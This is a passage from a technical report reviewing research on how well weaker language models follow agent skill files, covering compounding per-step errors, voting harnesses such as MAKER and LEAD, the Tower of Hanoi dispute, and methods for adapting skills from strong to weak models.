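The simplest remedy for poor selection is to install fewer skills. In Song and Wei's test, Haiku opened only useful skills in 74.5% of runs with 52 installed and in 29.3% with 202. A smaller library also saves context, since 202 descriptions at about 100 tokens each take up 20,000 tokens before work begins. But somebody has to decide which skills each team needs, and an agent gets no help with a task whose skill is missing. A company can instead keep the large library and have a search program show the model only a few candidates, although the program may leave out the right one. Li notes that searching a library as one flat list can become less accurate as the library grows. Users who know that a skill exists can also ask for it by name.

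Shorter skills reduce the number of instructions a model has to handle at once. But the easiest text to cut is often a rare exception, and the skill will then give the wrong result when that exception comes up. Splitting one long skill into five short ones keeps all the instructions but makes the library larger, so a model that already has trouble choosing could do worse. It may be better to keep one skill with a short main file and move the details on charts or pivot tables into separate files in its folder. The model then has to open the right file, but it chooses from a handful of options instead of hundreds.

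*AGENTIF* recommends dividing a long task into smaller ones with shorter instructions. For the spreadsheet, the harness could first give the model only the instructions for finding the faulty formulas, then those for correcting them, and finally those for checking and saving the file. This takes more calls to the model, and the harness needs a way to detect when each stage is finished. A mistake in an early stage can carry over into later ones.

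Giving out instructions gradually does not help much if the old ones still apply. In Multi-IF, another test that Kutomanov reviews, each turn of a conversation added a requirement while the earlier ones remained in force. The share of requirements that OpenAI's o1-preview met fell from 87.7% to 70.7% over three turns. The harness should therefore drop instructions for finished stages and repeat the rules that apply throughout, such as leaving the formatting alone. Repetition uses few tokens, and in MMMT-IF, a test with conversations of up to 20 turns, repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised compliance by an average of 22.3 points.

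Checking and correcting the finished work helps less. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) reports that when older open models revised their answers, the share of instructions they followed rose by at most 7 percentage points with two instructions and 4 with ten. In Vasileva's test, self-correction or taking the best of five attempts let models handle only one or two more requirements. Planning the answer in advance made no difference.

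## How small errors add up over many steps

A model can find the right skill, handle all its instructions and still fail because it gets one step wrong. A model that gets 99 steps in 100 right will complete a 69-step procedure only about half the time.

### The compounding law

Suppose a model carries out each step correctly with probability p, whatever happened on the other steps, and nobody repairs its mistakes. It then completes n steps with probability pⁿ. To find the length H that it completes with a chosen probability s, we set p^H = s and take logarithms:

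H = ln s / ln p

| Per-step accuracy | Chance of completing 20 steps | Chance of completing 100 steps | Length completed half the time | Length completed 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | under 0.01% | 7 steps | under 1 step |
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | 14 steps | 1 step |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 69 steps | 5 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 693 steps | 51 steps |

When per-step accuracy p is close to 1, the task length a model can complete half the time is roughly 0.69 / (1 − p) steps, so halving the error rate doubles that length. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that small improvements on single steps can bring large ones on long tasks. Testing a skill only on short tasks can miss this difference. Models with 99% and 99.9% accuracy would each probably make no mistakes on 20 separate steps, yet the second can complete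 procedures ten times as long. The same multiplication widens the gaps between models' scores when scoring is strict.

Real results often depart from the law. In the arithmetic tests of Panda and colleagues, models scored 63% on 5-step procedures and 20% on 95-step ones. If accuracy per step had been constant, the second score would have been about 0.02% (own calculation). One reason for the difference is that these scores are averages, and the best models still do well on long procedures where the others fail. Another is that some failures, such as an unreadable answer, happen once per answer rather than once per step.

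Repair changes the law too. Suppose a check after each step catches a share c of the wrong results and never rejects a right one, and the model redoes the step until the check passes. Each attempt then ends in a correct result with probability p, in an unnoticed error with probability (1 − p)(1 − c), and otherwise in another attempt. The accuracy of the finished step is

p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − c))

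If each step succeeds 95% of the time (p = 0.95) and a check catches 80% of errors (c = 0.8), the success rate per step rises to 99.0%, and the length of task completed half the time rises from 14 steps to 66. But c depends on the kind of mistake. For example, recalculating a workbook doesn't catch a formula whose range stops one row short.

### A running total with nothing to plan

Sinha and colleagues wanted to measure execution alone, so they designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt lists 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "alarm" stands for 88 and "coach" for −31, the correct total is 88 after "alarm" and 57 after "coach". In the main experiment, the models had to give each total without writing out any reasoning.

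The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion, running each 100 times. All except the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time, but their totals soon went wrong. Qwen3-32B stayed correct the longest, but even its chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. Within each family, larger models stayed correct for more turns, even though the task requires no extra knowledge.

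If a model fails half the time by turn 15, the compounding law implies an average accuracy of about 95.5% per turn (own calculation). That is well below its nearly perfect accuracy on the first turn, and Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy on single turns did fall as the task went on. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an early error carried forward could not have caused the decline.

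Models were almost perfect over many turns when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. When they had to add given numbers to a running total, their accuracy slowly declined, and it declined faster when they also had to look the numbers up. A tester who tests each operation in a skill separately could therefore overestimate how well a model will combine them and keep track of the result.

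A few of the failures were format errors. Qwen3-8B sometimes wrote out a sum such as "39 + 51 = 90" when the instructions allowed only the answer. The other models rarely made such mistakes.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested whether the decline came only from the growing amount of text in the context. They rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Even with an entirely correct history, the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were less accurate than at the start, so the added text caused some of the decline. But their accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history increased.

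Much larger models, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record was correct, but they too got worse as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They attribute it to training, which teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, so that a record full of wrong answers is likely to be followed by another wrong answer.

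Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in Qwen3 models with a thinking mode, which were trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful answers). Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. The training may have made them less likely to imitate what came before. The harness also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, which may help by making the model work on each new turn afresh. Telling the Gemma3 models to think step by step did not prevent the effect.

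Other remedies had mixed results. Showing a model only the most recent turns helped considerably, but this works only if those turns contain everything it needs, as they do when the task is to keep a running total. Asking models to recheck their earlier answers helped Gemma3 until the rechecking filled the context window. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly benefited, because they often made new mistakes while rechecking.

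Something similar may happen in realistic agent work. Sinha and colleagues judged from labelled records of failed runs that errors had led to further errors in about 48% of failures in ALFWorld, 33% in WebShop, a test of online shopping, and 20% in GAIA, a test of general assistants. This is much weaker evidence than the controlled experiment, because an agent that keeps repeating a mistake may not know how to avoid it.

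### How far reasoning extends a single answer

Sinha and colleagues also gave models whole lists of words at once and measured the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not handle more than six words. Models that reasoned first did far better. The last column shows the constant accuracy per step that would produce each result.

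| Model | Longest list at 80% success | Implied accuracy per step (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 words | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 words | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 words | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 words | 99.81% |

GPT-5 handled a list 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro did, although their implied accuracies differ by less than a fifth of a percentage point. Both models are from 2025, and current ones would probably handle longer lists. The task is easier than many real procedures because a model can add numbers in any order. In a follow-up with chains of matrix multiplications, models without written reasoning could not multiply even two matrices, and reasoning again made a large difference.

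Turning on a thinking mode is therefore an obvious first thing to try when a weak model has to follow a long skill. But it uses more tokens at every step, which reduces the saving from using a small model.

### The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi

A few months earlier, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle had started a public argument about whether models can follow a procedure at all. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 8 disks need 255 and 10 need 1,023.

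In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models from Anthropic, DeepSeek and OpenAI on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles, with 25 attempts at each size. The models solved small towers but began to fail at around 8 disks, and their success soon fell to almost zero. The researchers then put the solution algorithm in the prompt, so that "all it has to do is follow the steps", as Mirzadeh said in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM). The models still failed at about the same point. The same happened with Checkers Jumping, a puzzle about swapping two rows of pieces. The researchers found this surprising because working out a solution should take far more computation than carrying one out.

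Goedecke, a blogger who criticised the paper, noted that the algorithm let some models handle one more disk, though he agreed the effect was small. But one more disk doubles the number of moves, so under the compounding law a model needs about half the error rate per move to succeed as often.

That law may also help explain the sudden collapse. A model with a constant accuracy of 99.7% per move would solve 83% of 6-disk towers, 46% of 8-disk towers and 5% of 10-disk towers (own calculation). But constant accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but made its first mistake before move 50 with 12.

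Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the experiment measured how much text models would write. In one replication, a model stopped partway, writing that it did so "to avoid making this too long". Lawsen estimates that a move takes about 10 tokens, so the 64,000-token limit should allow 12 or 13 disks. He concedes that most models failed well before that, and suggests that they misjudged how many tokens they had left.

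Lawsen also pointed out that the River Crossing puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three. Shojaee and colleagues had counted these cases as failures. Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk tower, and nearly all the programs were correct, though he ran only a few trials.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested the explanation about output length by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, each time starting from the position it had reached. No single answer had to be long, but the model still ran into trouble at around 8 disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling from 4 disks on and often making legal moves back and forth that brought them no closer to a solution.

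Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable cases of River Crossing. Gemini reliably moved 100 pairs across with a boat for four, which can take about 200 moves, but had great difficulty with 5 pairs and a boat for three. Gemini could therefore complete a long solution when each move was easy to find, even though it found some short ones very hard.

Lawsen was right about the impossible puzzles, and his programs are good evidence that the models knew how to solve the tower, but not that they could carry out the moves themselves. Shojaee and colleagues' experiment is best read as evidence that a skill can't fix execution errors by describing a method the model already knows. It provides little evidence about how much a skill would help a model that doesn't know the method.

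### A million moves with a small model

Later in 2025, a small model solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without error. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 mini, which is not a reasoning model, inside a system called MAKER. The model made only one move per call.

Each prompt contained the rules, the previous move, the current position of the disks and a strategy that amounts to a very short prose skill. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the last move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that left it where it was. The model replied with its move and the new position, and the harness passed both to the next call. The earlier reasoning was not passed on, so old mistakes could not accumulate in the context.

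The harness asked for at least three answers at every step and accepted one only when it was three votes ahead of every other. It also discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, without trying to repair it. Short answers were wrong about once in 1,000, while those longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about once in 10. Discarding the long and malformed answers also made votes for the same step less likely to share an error.

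Meyerson and colleagues also estimated that GPT-4.1 mini would finish the task for far less money than OpenAI's o3-mini, even with the extra votes, although o3-mini made fewer errors per step. A weak model with a procedure did something that strong models had failed to do in one long answer. However, much of this success was due to the harness, which stored the position, divided up the work and counted the votes. An ordinary program can also solve the tower on its own, so the experiment is useful as a test of execution rather than as a way to solve the puzzle.

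### When voting helps and when it does harm

Suppose only two answers compete at each step, and the model gives the right one with probability p. The harness collects answers until one is k votes ahead. For every sequence of votes that ends with the right answer winning, there is a mirror image in which each vote goes the other way and the wrong answer wins. The winning side always has exactly k more votes, so the mirror image is ((1 − p)/p)^k times as likely as the original. The chance that the right answer wins is therefore

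1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With k = 3 and p = 0.99, (1 − p)/p is about 0.0101 and its cube is about one in a million, so the step is right 99.9999% of the time. The task length that the model can complete half the time rises from 69 steps to about 670,000. With p = 0.6, the cube is 0.296 and the step is right 77.1% of the time. With p = 0.45, the cube is 1.826 and the step is right only 35.4% of the time, which is worse than the 45% without voting.

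| Chance that one answer is right | With a lead of 3 votes | With a lead of 10 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.9999% | almost 100% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 98.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 45% | 35.4% | 11.9% |

Adding votes helps only when the model gives the right answer to a step more often than any single wrong answer. With two competing answers, this sets a floor of 50% accuracy, below which more votes make the final answer more likely to be wrong, however much a company spends on them. The floor is lower when the wrong answers are scattered, because the right answer can then be the most common with less than half the votes.

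A model above the floor can still be too expensive to use, because the number of calls it needs per step depends heavily on p. The lead a task needs grows only with the logarithm of its length, but it grows quickly as p approaches one half. For a 95% chance of getting through 1,048,575 steps, a model with 99% accuracy needs a lead of 4 and about 4 calls per step. At 90% it needs a lead of 8 and about 10 calls, and at 60% a lead of 42 and about 210 calls (own calculations from the formulas of Meyerson and colleagues).

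The formula also assumes that votes are independent. In a trial on 10,000 random steps, GPT-4.1 mini never got the same step wrong in two separate runs, but in the full task one step took 18 rounds of voting. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and in several answers the model mistook the first disk in one list for the top one. The right answer eventually won, but the whole run would have failed if slightly more votes had contained the same mistake.

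Voting helped much less in the running-total experiment, where Sinha and colleagues found only a marginal gain for Gemma3 12B. When each turn contained two words, models without reasoning usually got the total wrong, so most votes would have been for wrong answers. The votes for a turn also came from the same context, including its earlier errors, so they may not have been independent.

### Steps that a model usually gets wrong

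A model can have a high average accuracy per step and still be right less than half the time on a few steps. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found such steps in Checkers Jumping. The board has n red pieces on the left, n blue pieces on the right and one empty cell between them, and the player has to swap the two colours by sliding and jumping. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 168 for n = 12. As in MAKER, the prompt contained the strategy, and the model made one move per call.

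In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any step. In Checkers Jumping it made almost no errors on most steps, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time. When it made an error, it had usually chosen a correct move but written down the new board incorrectly, leaving out one piece from a long row of identical red ones. GPT-5.2 tended to add a blue piece. In each call, the model had only the board it was given, so it could not detect an error from an earlier call.

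Voting can't fix steps that a model usually gets wrong, and even one such step can make voting harmful in an otherwise easy procedure. Suppose a skill has 29 steps that a model gets right 99.9% of the time and one that it gets right 40% of the time. Without voting, the model completes the skill 39% of the time. Voting on each step until one answer leads by three votes makes the 29 easy steps almost perfect, but it lowers accuracy on the hard step to 23%, so the model completes the whole skill only about 23% of the time. The average accuracy per step, which is 97.9% before voting, doesn't reveal this problem.

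Pushkin and Abbé's method, LEAD, first samples several answers for the next step and accepts the result if they all agree. If they don't, the model plans eight steps ahead from both the current position and the previous one. The harness throws away any plan that contradicts the moves already made and takes a vote among the rest. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved.

| Model and puzzle size | One step per call | With voting | LEAD |
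|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, n = 11 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini, n = 12 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini, n = 13 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2, n = 15 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, n = 16 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, n = 14 | 0% | 100% | 84% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, n = 16 | 0% | 0% | 60% |

GPT-5.2 with voting never solved the puzzle at n = 15 but nearly always solved the longer one at n = 16, so the number of steps mattered less than whether one of them was below the floor. At n = 14, Qwen did better with plain voting than with LEAD. The extra planning also uses many more tokens. At n = 12, o4-mini used about 0.4 million per puzzle with one step per call, 1.3 million with voting and 5.6 million with LEAD.

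LEAD works partly because a record of correct steps can help a model, the opposite of the harm that Sinha and colleagues found from a record of errors. When the first step of GPT-5.2's plan was correct, the following steps usually were too. At n = 15, it often got the hardest step wrong when it started there but got it right when it started a few moves earlier. Deleting all history is therefore a safe choice when the record may contain mistakes, but it also removes this benefit.

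Different models found very different steps hard, so Pushkin and Abbé suggest that combining models might get past them. They also suspect that giving each piece its own label would prevent many of the counting errors, since the numbered disks of the Tower of Hanoi caused much less trouble. They did not test either idea.

### What a procedure needs before voting can work

MAKER's method depends on dividing a procedure into steps that a model can do separately. Meyerson and colleagues chose those steps themselves. In a smaller experiment, they let GPT-4.1 mini break up multiplication problems on its own and vote on the parts. With enough votes, it solved every problem with two 5-digit numbers and about 95% of those with 6-digit numbers. However, many office tasks lack the natural way of splitting up that multiplication has.

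The harness must also have an exact record of the current state, so that it can give each call everything the step requires. Spreadsheet repair suits this fairly well, because the workbook holds the state and the harness could show the model one faulty formula, the cells around it and the relevant instruction. Negotiation by email is much less suitable, because a sentence from three weeks ago may affect the next reply.

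The harness also has to be able to compare answers. MAKER counted two answers as the same only if the moves matched exactly. Two different formulas can give the same correct total, so a spreadsheet harness would do better to compare the calculated values. The harness should also hold the vote before it carries out an action, since it can't take back a sent email.

Independent errors are harder to get. If the worker's skill leaves out whether the monthly totals should include refunds, a model may make the same wrong guess in every vote. Rewording the prompt between votes, as Meyerson and colleagues suggest, may help with accidental misreadings, but it can't supply the missing rule.

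Finally, voting adds to the company's bill. A skill with 20 steps and three votes per step needs at least 60 calls. If the small model costs a tenth as much per call as a large one, this can still be cheaper than 20 calls to the large model, but the extra votes cut the price advantage from tenfold to at most about threefold.

To check in advance whether the method is likely to work, a tester can save the state before each step of a few successful runs and have the weak model repeat every step 20 times. The worst step matters more than the average. If the model gets a step right 18 times out of 20, voting will probably correct the occasional errors. If it gives the same wrong answer 12 times, the company would do better to send that step to a stronger model or move it into code.

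## Steps that the skill leaves unsaid

Voting can correct a step that a model sometimes gets wrong, but not one it never attempts. Lan and colleagues suspect that weak models often skip steps because the skill doesn't mention them. A strong model looks over a workbook before changing it and reads the changed cells afterwards without being told to, while a weak model given the same skill only makes the change.

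Authors who follow Anthropic's guide are likely to leave out these steps. The guide tells them to run Claude on typical tasks without a skill, note where it fails, and write just enough to fix those failures. If they do this with Opus, the skill will cover Opus's failures, and they will have no reason to write down a step that Opus takes unprompted. The guide also tells authors to test with every model they plan to use, but someone who publishes a skill can't know which models other people will run.

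### Comparing a strong run with a weak one

Lan and colleagues call their remedy Skill Transfer. The strong model first attempts 20 training tasks with the original skill, up to five times each, and tasks it never solves are dropped. The weak model then attempts the remaining tasks with the same skill. Another model reads each pair of runs side by side and turns each run into a list of steps. Each step gets one of six general labels (setup, execute, validate, recover, output or other) and a short tag for what the agent did, such as "reread the edited cells".

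The difference between the two lists is an edit distance, the lowest total penalty for lining them up while keeping each in its original order. Two paired steps add 0 if their labels and tags both match, 0.5 if only the labels match, 0.75 if only the tags match, and 1 if neither does. A step without a partner adds 1. In the worked example by Lan and colleagues, both runs have five steps and the distance is 4.0. The runs below are invented, but they give the same distance.

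| Strong run | Weak run | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Setup: open the skill | Setup: open the skill | 0 |
| Setup: inspect the sheet | – | 1 |
| Execute: correct the formulas | Execute: type in fixed totals | 0.5 |
| Validate: reread the edited cells | Recover: rerun a failing script | 1 |
| Output: save under a new name | Output: save over the original | 0.5 |
| – | Validate: recalculate the workbook | 1 |
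| | **Total** | **4.0** |

No other alignment of these runs gives a smaller distance than 4.0. To compare runs of different lengths, the method divides the distance by the total number of steps, which gives 4.0 / (5 + 5) = 0.40. This is close to the maximum for two five-step runs. Pairing their steps in order gives a distance of at most 5, so their normalized distance can't exceed 0.50, although the formula appears to allow values up to 1.

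The distance measures how much the runs differ but doesn't show what to change in the skill. A diagnosing model therefore matches the steps again, this time ignoring their order, and sorts the differences into five types.

| Type of gap | In the invented runs | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| Missing step | The weak model never inspects the sheet | Require the step and state when it is complete |
| Weakly done step | It recalculates but doesn't reread the cells | Sharpen the instruction, or make the model reject a wrong result |
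| Wrong extra step | It reruns a script that keeps failing | Forbid the step |
| Steps out of order | It saves the file before checking it | Change the order |
| Wrong skill | None, since both models open the same skill | Extend the description of the right skill |

The diagnosing model groups similar gaps from different tasks so the repair addresses a general weakness. A gap qualifies if it appears in at least one failed run, or in two runs that passed despite it. Another model then edits the skill, and the weak model tries the training tasks again. This repeats for up to six rounds. The version that does best on 30 separate validation tasks becomes the adapted skill.

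One repair shows why a single round may not be enough. After an early patch, GPT-4.1 mini recalculated its workbooks more often but still didn't check the results properly. Inadequate checking appeared in seven failed training tasks, more than before the patch. In one, the model only confirmed that the file existed. In another, it read back cells D4 to G4 when the results were in D3 to G3. The diagnosing model then proposed a stricter procedure: reopen the saved file, check the cells named in the request, check the first and last edited rows and one other, and confirm that a cell outside the edited area hasn't changed.

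### Results for eight weak cases

Lan and colleagues tested the method on 200 spreadsheet requests from online forums, 70 questions about old US Treasury bulletins (OfficeQA) and 150 data-analysis questions (DABench). They compared it with the method in *EvoSkill* (Alzubi, Provenzano and colleagues, 2026), which was designed to improve skills without using runs from a stronger model. One agent attempts the tasks, a second compares its failed runs with the correct answers, and a third writes or revises a skill. In single runs by Alzubi and colleagues, EvoSkill raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on OfficeQA from 60.6% to 67.9%.

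All four methods in the table use the same weak model. The last column gives the pass rate of the strong model (GPT-5.4 for the GPT rows and Qwen3.5-122B for the Qwen rows) with the original skill.

| Weak model and test | No skill | Original skill | EvoSkill | Skill Transfer | Strong model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, spreadsheets | 15.5% | 25.5% | 36.5% | 48.5% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, spreadsheets | 48.0% | 39.5% | 50.0% | 51.5% | 67.5% |
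| GPT-4.1 mini, OfficeQA | 17.1% | 8.6% | 14.3% | 18.6% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, OfficeQA | 21.4% | 14.3% | 27.1% | 30.0% | 57.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, DABench | 74.7% | 68.7% | 79.3% | 80.7% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, DABench | 77.3% | 81.3% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, spreadsheets | 22.0% | 15.5% | 17.0% | 26.0% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B, DABench | 19.3% | 7.3% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 74.0% |

The adapted skill scored higher than the original in all eight cases, by 4.7 to 23.0 points. But the original lowered scores in six of them, and a company can delete a harmful skill, so it is fairer to compare the adapted skill with no skill. Compared with no skill, GPT-4.1 mini gained 33.0 points on spreadsheets, and the other seven gains were between 1.5 and 8.7 points. Of the 14.7 points that Qwen3.5-2B gained over the original skill, 12.0 only made up for the loss the original had caused.

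Several of these differences are too small to mean much. GPT-4.1 mini's gain of 1.5 points on OfficeQA amounts to one question out of 70. With 200 tasks, a pass rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 points. The 33-point gain is far too large to be due to chance.

The EvoSkill column helps show how much the strong model's runs contributed. With GPT-5.4 mini, EvoSkill came within 3 points of Skill Transfer on all three tests, so looking at the weak model's own failures worked almost as well. The strong runs seem to have helped more with GPT-4.1 mini's spreadsheet results and with both Qwen models, where Skill Transfer led by 8.7 to 12.0 points.

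The two Qwen models gained little over their baselines, and Lan and colleagues say that explicit steps can't easily fix failures that come from a lack of capability. A lack of capability may explain the small gains, but these models also had a weaker teacher. Qwen3.5-122B supplied the reference runs, made the diagnosis and edited the skill, while GPT-5.4 did all of this for the GPT models. Separating the two explanations would require having GPT-5.4 adapt a skill for the small Qwen models.

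### Why a sound skill can do harm

According to Lan and colleagues, a skill built around a strong model's unstated steps can mislead a weak model that doesn't take them. Their distance measurements suggest that this explanation is incomplete. On spreadsheets, the original skill made GPT-5.4 mini work more like GPT-5.4, cutting the normalized distance between them by about half, from 0.227 to 0.111, but the weak model's pass rate fell. Both weak GPT models showed the same pattern on OfficeQA.

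One explanation is that the labels record whether a model checked its work but little about how well it checked. Another is that the skill led the model to attempt a procedure it couldn't carry out.

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found an example of the second in *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*. They had five models write skills from the earlier runs of six models, then tested the skills on new tasks in five fields. After reading a spreadsheet skill, Qwen3.5-9B inspected workbooks more often before editing them, as the hypothesis implies it should. It also switched from rewriting whole tables to editing cells in place. This preserved the layout but took more complicated code, and the model made more mistakes despite inspecting first.

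In that study, skills lowered the score in 25% of the 150 combinations, each averaged over three runs. How often this happened didn't depend only on a model's strength. By a count of the published results, scores fell in 11 of 25 combinations for Qwen3.5-9B and in only one for GPT-5.4, but in nine for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a strong model. Many of the losses were only a point or two, and some are probably due to chance.

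A skill can also contain bad advice. The original spreadsheet skill always required formulas and prohibited computed values, although some requests call for fixed values. The version adapted for GPT-5.4 mini makes the choice depend on the request and adds formula patterns, such as one for averaging the latest filled cells in a row. Lan and colleagues didn't test these edits separately from the added inspection and checking steps, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from steps the original left unsaid.

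Some skills help weaker models without being adapted for them. *VeriSkill* (2026) reports that every model that used the same skill for writing programs in Dafny, a language whose software checks proofs that a program is correct, gained 15.3 to 43.7 points. The checker may explain part of these gains, because it finds errors whether or not the model looks for them. Even with the skill, the weaker models had lower pass rates than the stronger ones.

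### The strong model also improves

Lan and colleagues gave the adapted spreadsheet skills back to GPT-5.4. Its pass rate rose from 67.5% with the original skill to 76.5% with the one adapted for GPT-4.1 mini, and to 81.3% with the one adapted for GPT-5.4 mini. The 81.3% figure doesn't correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 200, so it must be an average over several runs or come from a different number of tasks.

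They treat this as a benefit of the method, but it also changes the gap between the models. The table shows how many points each weak model trails GPT-5.4 by on spreadsheets when both have the same skill (own calculation).

| Weak model | Gap without a skill | Gap with the original skill | Gap with the adapted skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 43.5 | 42.0 | 28.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.0 | 28.0 | 29.8 |

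The same method narrowed one gap by 15.5 points and widened the other by 18.8. Most of the widening came from the original skill, which helped GPT-5.4 and harmed GPT-5.4 mini. The adapted version undid that harm, but it helped GPT-5.4 slightly more. In this report's terms, the skill adapted for GPT-5.4 mini amplified ability even though it was meant to help the weaker model.

Neither weak model reached the 59.0% that GPT-5.4 passed without a skill. GPT-4.1 mini closed 76% of its gap to that score and GPT-5.4 mini closed 32%. On DABench, the adapted skill fully substituted for the stronger model's ability. GPT-5.4 mini passed 86.0% with it, more than the 82.0% that GPT-5.4 passed without a skill.

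Lan and colleagues think that GPT-5.4 benefited because it had been taking some of the steps inconsistently. Other experiments suggest that a weaker model's mistakes can produce useful instructions for a stronger one. In *Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 did better on five of six measures with rules learned from Sonnet's errors than with rules learned from its own. Opus made few basic mistakes, so its own library contained few basic rules. In *WikiSkill* (2026), skills that Qwen-3.5-4B developed for OfficeQA lowered its own score from 30.2% to 28.5% but raised that of the larger Qwen-3.6-27B from 42.1% to 52.9%.

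### When the step was already in the text

*Evolving to Match Capabilities* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents the most direct challenge to the idea that weak models fail because skills leave steps unsaid. The paper tested models on 607 tasks with and without skills, then selected 103 on which the skill helped stronger models clearly more than weak ones. On these tasks, skills added 29.2 points for the strongest group of models and 1.2 for the weakest. In 86% of the weak models' failed runs with a skill, the model broke a requirement that was already in the skill's text.

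They then looked for the first visible failure in each run and assigned the tasks 131 labels.

| Type of failure | Labels | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Using tools | 51 | The model stops after an error, or treats a file format as a tool |
| Following instructions | 35 | It meets only some of the stated requirements |
| Keeping track of the task | 28 | It works on an example from the skill instead of the user's file |
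| Checking the result | 17 | It delivers a complete but wrong answer without an effective check |

Missing checks, which are central to Lan and colleagues' hypothesis, were the least common type. But a run that fails early ends before a check would matter, so counting only first failures makes missing checks look rarer than they are. Yang and colleagues also chose these tasks because weak models gained less from the skills on them, so the 86% figure may not hold for skills in general.

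The two studies are easier to reconcile if a skill can include a step without stating it clearly enough for the model to act on. The original spreadsheet skill already included an instruction to verify the work, but it had no list of cells to read back and no rule for when to stop. Yang and colleagues recommend stating each requirement as an action, a target and a condition for completion.

Their case studies include a step that really was missing. A spreadsheet skill gave a command for recalculating the workbook that began with "python", but only "python3" worked on the computer. With one rewritten version of the skill, Qwen3.6-flash wrote all 160 formulas, received an error message and ended its turn. Another version included the alternative command and a required check against the raw data. With that version, the model tried again with "python3", and the check then revealed that a lookup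 was off by two columns, which recalculation had not detected. After two more corrections, the workbook passed all six tests.

This kind of rewriting doesn't require a record of a strong model doing the task. Kimi K3 rewrote the skills using only the task, the original skill and a list of the agent's tools, and the average score of three weak models rose from 29.4% to 38.7%. When the weak models rewrote the skills themselves under the same conditions, the average fell to 27.1%. They evidently couldn't identify from the text alone which steps they would miss.

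The gain is less certain than it looks, because Yang and colleagues ran each combination only once. The weakest model, Gemma-4-E4B, rose from 2.9% to 17.0%, but it scored 10.4% when they later reran it with the original skill. Kimi K3 also rewrote each skill for one task, so we can't tell from the scores whether the new text would work on another task.

### Missing procedure or missing ability

A company can use the same comparison to decide whether to rewrite a skill or stop using the weak model for a task. If making a step explicit fixes the failure, the model was missing part of the procedure. If the model attempts a clearly stated step and still fails, it probably lacks the ability to carry it out.

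For the office worker's totals, the tester could add an instruction to reopen the saved file and compare the new total with the sum of rows 2 to 31. The weak model should then repeat the failed tasks several times, with and without the new instruction, and try new workbooks with similar faults.

| What happens with the explicit step | Likely cause | What to try next |
|---|---|---|
| The model takes the step and also succeeds on new workbooks | Missing procedure | Keep the new instruction |
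| It takes the step but still gets the wrong total | Missing ability at that step | Use code or a stronger model for the step |
| It still skips the step | Too many instructions, or an unclear one | Give it the step alone, with a condition for completion |
| It succeeds only on the workbooks used to write the instruction | The instruction is too specific | Rewrite it and test on new files |

One failed repair doesn't show that a model lacks the ability. GPT-4.1 mini needed more than the first instruction to recalculate, and a change of wording alone can sometimes affect the result. But adding detail can't fix every failure, because the model still has to apply each new instruction, as in Ryle's regress. The failures that Yang and colleagues saw after rewriting included editing a script without rerunning it, repeating a call that had already failed, and stopping before writing the file.

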